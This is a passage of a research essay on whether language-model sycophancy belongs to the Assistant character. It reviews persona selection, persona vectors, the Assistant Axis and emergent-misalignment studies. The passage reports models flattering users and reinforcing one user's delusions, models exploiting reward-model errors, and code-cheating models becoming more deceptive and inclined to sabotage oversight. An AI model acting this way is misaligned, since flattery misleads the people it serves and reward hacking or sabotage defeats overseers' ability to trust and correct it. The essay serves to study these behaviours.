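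One way to check would be to attach the adapter to the version of Llama that was trained on the documents but never rewarded for following them, then present it with another model's biased reply as its own. If it still said it had added the population to please its reward model, that explanation would have come from the documents, and the same explanation from the finished model would be poor evidence of a motive. If it gave no such reason, the finished model's explanation would deserve more weight.

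## Could flattery be a trait of the character the model plays?

The Llama copy's candid reviewer said, in the first person, that it had quoted a population figure to please its reward model. A novelist could write the same line for a scheming character without sharing that character's ambitions. A third account of sycophancy relies on this difference between author and character. Pretraining teaches a language model to write many kinds of people, and later training settles on one of them, the Assistant, whose personality includes flattery. On this account, the network itself has no aim to please anyone, but the flattery is still more than a style, because a character's beliefs and goals affect what he claims as well as how he says it.

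*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone with a single persona may write formally at work and casually to friends, as long as the way they respond to each situation stays constant. So a flatterer who turns blunt with a client who hates compliments can still be one consistent character.

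### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, published by Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate a wide range of characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the system behaves. They credit the idea to earlier writers. In their main example, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that has only been pretrained continues a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The model has David write a lukewarm reference, which requires some representation of what he wants. Marks and colleagues think it is reasonable to attribute goals to David, or to the Assistant, even if it is a mistake to attribute them to the network.

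Their model predicts what training will do by asking what sort of character would give answer *y* to prompt *x*. In its strictest form, training works like Bayes' rule over characters *c*:

$$P(c \mid x, y) = \frac{P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)}{\sum_{c'} P(y \mid x, c')\,P(c')}.$$

Marks and colleagues think this strict form is somewhat too strong for the evidence, but it shows how a character could come to flatter users. In an example with invented numbers, the Assistant might be a candid expert, an eager pleaser or a confused novice. When a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5, the expert agrees 1 per cent of the time, the pleaser 60 per cent and the novice 30 per cent. When the user suggests no answer, the expert and the pleaser get sums right 99 per cent of the time and the novice half the time.

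| Character | Before training (%) | After one reply agreeing that 18 − 12 is 5 (%) | After four correct answers to neutral sums as well (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid expert | 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Eager pleaser | 10 | 38 | 84 |
| Confused novice | 30 | 58 | 8 |

Agreeing with one wrong sum mostly makes the Assistant look ignorant. Correct answers to neutral questions, which are plentiful in ordinary training, distinguish a character who agrees in order to be liked from one who doesn't know the answer. Once training has selected the character who wants to be liked, the model should also start giving compliments and withholding criticism, even if training never rewarded either, because people who agree with wrong sums to be liked tend to do those things too.

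Marks and colleagues rely partly on surprising training results. Models trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people, a result known as emergent misalignment. A model trained to use archaic names for birds stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century. When the prompts in the insecure-code experiment explicitly asked for insecure code, the broad misalignment didn't appear. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who plays a bully in a school play and learns to act rather than to bully. Similarly, training the Assistant to give compliments should make it a flatterer if the compliments are unrequested, but leave it about as candid as before if the user asked for them.

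These explanations are less convincing because they came after the results. If the insecure-code models had stayed benign, a defender of the theory could have pointed out that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones. But the theory only requires malice to become more likely than it was before training, and the bird-name result is harder to explain away. A prediction about flattery written down before the experiment would be better evidence than either result.

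The essay cites evidence from inside models that representations mostly survive later training. Sparse autoencoders trained on a pretrained model usually work on the finished assistant, and in one study under 1 per cent of features were specific to the finished model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotion is as easy to read from the activations of pretrained models as from those of their assistant versions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) extracts sycophancy directions from both pretrained and final versions and reaches the same conclusions with either. These results show that the model inherited its concepts from pretraining, but they don't show that it is playing a character, because any model that can follow a dialogue has to represent emotion and agreement.

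The few features that appear only after later training often concern refusals, questions about the model's emotions, and responses to false information. Later training may therefore have partly created, rather than selected, the way an assistant reacts to a user's false claim. This complicates the view that sycophancy is a trait of the character the model plays.

### Persona vectors

If flattery is a trait, we should be able to measure how much of it the current character has. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Persona Vectors* (2025). (This is a different Chen from the one who traced the attention heads that carry a user's opinion.) Their automated pipeline starts from a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, evil or a tendency to make things up. It generates some responses that show the trait and some that don't, then filters out the poor examples. The vector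 *v* is the direction that separates the two sets in the model's activations.

Adding the vector while the model runs brings out the trait. Researchers can also use it as a gauge. If $\bar h_{\text{old}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{new}}$ are the model's average activations before and after fine-tuning, and *v* has length one, then

$$(\bar h_{\text{new}} - \bar h_{\text{old}}) \cdot v$$

is how far the training has moved the model towards the trait. As Marks and colleagues summarise the results, training data, instructions and examples in the prompt all move a model along the same vectors. They take this as support for the character account, since training then seems to do something similar to telling the model whom to play. The vectors also split into finer features that respond to pretraining text. The one for evil, for example, contains features for insults, conspiracy theories and psychological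 manipulation.

This evidence is ambiguous for sycophancy. A single sycophancy vector captures both praise and agreement, which researchers can steer separately. That separation doesn't count against the character account, because a trait may well consist of several habits that occur together in the same people. But a fine-tuned model that had only learned to praise users effusively would also move along the vector. To tell a change of character from a change of style, researchers would need to fine-tune a model on compliments alone and check whether it also began to agree with wrong sums.

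The sycophancy vector is also not an especially strong way to control sycophancy. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) compares ways of reducing sycophancy on 50 scenarios, where lower scores are better. Persona vectors scored 0.43, while the study's own features and the best written instruction each scored 0.33. The persona-vector scores had a spread of 0.21, so the difference is suggestive at most.

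### Playing a sceptic

A better test of the character account is whether a change of role changes how much a model agrees, even when nobody built the role with sycophancy in mind. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, ran this test on Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. They took ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate, each of them the difference between the model's activations in that role and in its default state. For comparison they built a vector from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. They then asked 300 philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion, and measured

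$$s = \log p(\text{user's answer}) - \log p(\text{other answer}).$$

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the user's opinion, before steering | 59.7% | 84% |
| Reduction in *s* from the three critical roles, as a share of the purpose-built vector's | 68% | 98% |
| Average change in *s* from random vectors of the same strength | −0.15 | −0.76 |
| Distance of the critical roles beyond the random average, in standard deviations | 2.5 to 3.8 | 1.0 to 1.7 |

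Steering Gemma towards a sceptic reduced its agreement much more than random pushes did. The result on Qwen is less convincing, because random pushes also reduced its agreement a lot. Qwen steered towards the Skeptic or the Judge still answered all 16 factual test questions correctly, so those roles did not simply make it contrary. In one philosophy conversation, the unsteered Gemma told a user posing as John Locke that it was "an honor to converse with such an influential mind", whereas with the Skeptic vector it respectfully disagreed.

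A simple version of the character account predicts that agreeable-sounding roles will increase sycophancy, but Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator had weak and inconsistent effects. This counts against that version, though the effects may have been weak because Qwen already agreed so often that there was little room for an increase. The choice of roles may also explain the result, since none of the three is a flatterer. A peacekeeper, for example, might tell both sides that they are wrong. Vectors for a courtier and a yes-man would be a fairer test.

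### The Assistant Axis

Kelkar and colleagues borrowed their role vectors from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, who mapped where the Assistant stands among other characters. They had three models, the two above and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role they collected 1,200 answers, discarded those in which the model hadn't taken on the part, and averaged the activations over the rest. The main way the roles differed was in how much they resembled the ordinary Assistant. The team therefore defined an axis as

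$$a = \bar h_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar h_r,$$

where $\bar h_r$ is the average activation for role *r*.

To see what this direction meant before assistant training, they steered pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama along it and had them complete openings such as "I would describe myself as". The models increasingly described themselves as friendly, kind and helpful, and named jobs such as therapist and consultant. In the finished models, the traits closest to the default Assistant were calm and methodical for Gemma, and included diplomatic, generous and supportive for Llama. So the Assistant seems to inherit much of its manner from helpful people in the pretraining text. Such people soften bad news and encourage beginners, which can easily become mild flattery. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short introduction to the essay, adds that the company deliberately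 trains Claude to respond warmly.

The axis may also explain why the Collaborator role had so little effect. In Qwen, the collaborator and the facilitator are among the five roles most similar to the default Assistant. Subtracting the Assistant from such a similar role could leave a vector that has little to do with being accommodating.

However, the most alarming flattery in the study came from models that had moved away from their default Assistant character. Conversations about coding and writing kept the models near that default, but conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about whether the model was conscious, pulled them away. In one of these, a simulated user came to believe they were discovering a new theory of AI sentience and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen answered, "You're not losing touch with reality", and later called the user a pioneer. Lu and colleagues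 describe its replies as "sycophantic reinforcement of the user's beliefs".

They reran the conversation with activation capping, which prevents the model from straying too far from the Assistant. If *v* is the axis direction and τ the lowest value allowed, the activation becomes

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0).$$

The formula leaves *h* · *v* unchanged when it is above τ and raises it to τ when it is below. With capping, Qwen hedged and suggested healthier behaviour. On separate prompts that told the models to play harmful characters, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent without reducing the models' general abilities.

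If sycophancy belonged only to the Assistant, keeping a model close to the Assistant would make it more sycophantic, or at least no less. Here it made the model less sycophantic. One explanation is that several characters flatter in different ways. The Assistant is encouraging, as a tutor might be, while the character that Qwen drifted into was a devoted companion who validated everything. This fits the character account, but it means there may be no single sycophantic trait to find. The evidence is limited to a few conversations, and Lu and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy along the axis. A straightforward next step would be to run a standard test of false agreement at several positions on the axis.

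The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, so the character changes with the conversation. This drift could suggest an aim to please, but an author continuing a dialogue between a mystic and a machine would also let the machine turn mystical, without wanting the mystic's approval.

### Features for a helpful assistant

OpenAI researchers instead studied the Assistant by making it behave badly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in narrow areas, such as health or car maintenance, and it became malicious on other topics. Using a sparse autoencoder trained on pretraining text, they found a feature, which they called the "toxic persona", that became more active in every misaligned model. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o malicious,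 and turning it down suppressed the malice in the fine-tuned models. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice also made another model malicious. Because a reward contains far less information than a written example, the team suspects that training drew on a representation the model already had.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, covers the features that became less active in the damaged models. The feature that fell most, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, is normally strongest on the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages. Turning it back up reduced misalignment to below 1 per cent in all the damaged models, and they stayed coherent. Answers read as clear, neutral, practical advice with the feature turned up, and became abstract and whimsical with it turned down.

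None of this work measured sycophancy, but it suggests that ingratiation isn't central to the character. The ten features that OpenAI lists as best restoring good behaviour cover explanations, answers to questions, planning advice and formal documents, and none is about praise. The closest is a feature for supportive advice from peers, with sympathetic personal anecdotes, which resembles the "yeah, me too" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. If these features describe the Assistant, flattery is more like a bad habit of a competent adviser than the character's main purpose. A direct test would turn the assistant-persona feature up and down and count compliments and false agreements.

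### From fictional people to the Assistant

According to the character account, a feature that responds to Nero's courtiers can make Claude flatter a user because the model uses the same representations for the Assistant as for other characters, so strengthening one of them changes the character the model is playing. Marks and colleagues cite those experiments as evidence for this view, but the roses result alone is consistent with almost any account.

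Experiments that change the training stories instead of the activations are better evidence. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about a human adviser and someone seeking help. In 100 of the stories, the help-seeker insults the adviser, who then gives subtly harmful advice while remaining friendly. Afterwards, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of ordinary conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. When the training stories had no sabotage, it did so in 0.9 per cent of conversations with a rude user.

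The researchers then tested which characters the Assistant copies. They gave helpful and dismissive characters different odd habits. When told not to do something, for example, helpful characters brought up bees and dismissive ones brought up crows. The Assistant mostly picked up the helpful characters' habit, but it copied the dismissive characters more when a system prompt made the model play an unhelpful persona. This suggests that fawning courtiers influence the Assistant's behaviour less than patient tutors who overpraise their pupils. Researchers could check by giving courtiers and tutors different signature compliments and seeing which the Assistant adopts.

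The researchers say their results may conflict with the persona selection model, because the stories contain no AI characters. If training only gives evidence about the Assistant, a story the Assistant tells about a vengeful adviser should mainly show that the Assistant can tell stories. Flattery in fiction may therefore influence a model more directly than the theory allows.

In the same experiments, before any training on stories, Kimi-K2.6 sometimes gave harmful advice to rude users. The transcripts showed it withdrawing its earlier safe advice, apparently treating the insult as a rejection of that advice. The researchers think this was sycophancy rather than malice.

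### Could something outside the character have aims?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for everything the system does. At one extreme, which they call the operating system view, the network simulates characters as neutrally as a computer runs programs, and any goals belong to the characters. At the other extreme, the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals and plays the Assistant for its own reasons.

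A middle position, the router view, matters most for sycophancy. Suppose that later training rewards keeping users engaged, and the model learns a simple rule for choosing which character to play:

$$c^* = \arg\max_{c}\; \hat{E}\,[\text{engagement} \mid c, \text{user}].$$

Each character behaves naturally and none of them wants to keep the user talking, but the system as a whole still has what Marks and colleagues call a "non-persona drive towards user engagement". The same could happen with false agreement. A model might answer most people as a sceptical expert but switch to a sincere believer for a user who thinks there is a secret base under Denver Airport. The switching would please the user even though neither character would be flattering anyone.

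Flattery could be a trait of the character even if the model still represents the truth while it agrees with a user's false claim, because an author who knows the truth can write a character who doesn't. Persona vectors would give a better check. If they showed the model's activations moving towards a different character whenever a user's beliefs changed, and those moves tended to increase approval, the aim to please would lie in the choice of character.

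Some evidence already suggests that preferences extend beyond what a model writes as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task that the model prefers and one that it avoids, and let the model finish the message. It chose heads, the preferred task, 88 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent. Across 50 variations, the pretrained version typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances. Either the network has acquired preferences, or the Assistant's traits affect everything it writes. A similar test for sycophancy would have the model write a user's next message after a mistaken compliment from the Assistant. If the model tended to write delighted replies, that would suggest that the interest in approval extends beyond what it writes as the character.

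### Following a reward model's errors

The character account has more trouble explaining models trained to exploit reward-model errors. Hardly anyone in the pretraining text puts chocolate in salad dressing to get a higher score from a program, so later training had few, if any, such characters to select.

The documents a model reads in training can change the character it plays. Marks and colleagues describe a model that read many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had never seen an example. In the reward-model experiment, the character who best fits both the documents and the rewarded answers is an AI that wants high scores, and that character would also exploit biases that training never rewarded. This fits the finding that the relevant features in the Haiku model were active in every conversation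 with the Assistant and almost inactive outside that format. But training had only ever rewarded the Assistant's replies, so a habit tied to the format would produce the same pattern.

If the Assistant wants high scores, then there is still a motive to please, and the dispute is only about whether it belongs to the character or the model. The theory also risks explaining any result if its proponents can always propose a suitable character. To be testable, it has to predict which other traits come with the one that training rewarded. Wang and colleagues provide a hint that it can. They found that models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly malicious, but did become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. We would expect roughly this from a character who cheats, but not from a fixed habit of cheating on code.

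### Predictions on the four tests

| Test | What the character account predicts | How the other readings differ |
|---|---|---|
| Whose flattery activates the feature? | Any flatterer's, including the Assistant's | The register reading agrees, but the motive reading expects chiefly the model's own |
| How much does one feature cover? | Whatever occurs together in people who are eager to please, such as praise, giving in and apologising too much | The motive reading expects anything that wins approval, and the register reading expects only wording |
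| What changes when it is turned up? | Tone, claims and how the model describes itself | The register reading expects only tone to change, and the motive reading expects claims to change where that would please |
| What happens when the evaluator's tastes change? | The model adapts to tastes that such a person would notice and care about | The motive reading expects it to adapt to any known taste, and the register reading expects no change |

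The last test best distinguishes the accounts. A character who is eager to please would become blunt for a user who hates flattery, but wouldn't start adding decimal places because a scoring program rewards them. If a model with no special training did adapt to arbitrary preferences after reading about them, that would be evidence for a more general aim.

Another test is to change the character. Researchers could ask a model to play a harsh reviewer who doesn't care about being liked, then have two users submit the same essay, one proud of it and one who thinks it is poor. If the flattery belongs to the Assistant character, the reviewer should judge the essay the same way for both users. If the reviews stayed harsh in tone but still leaned toward what each user hoped to hear, and this happened across many different roles, the tendency would not depend on any one character. That would be strong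 evidence against the character account, and it would also be hard to explain as a style of speech.
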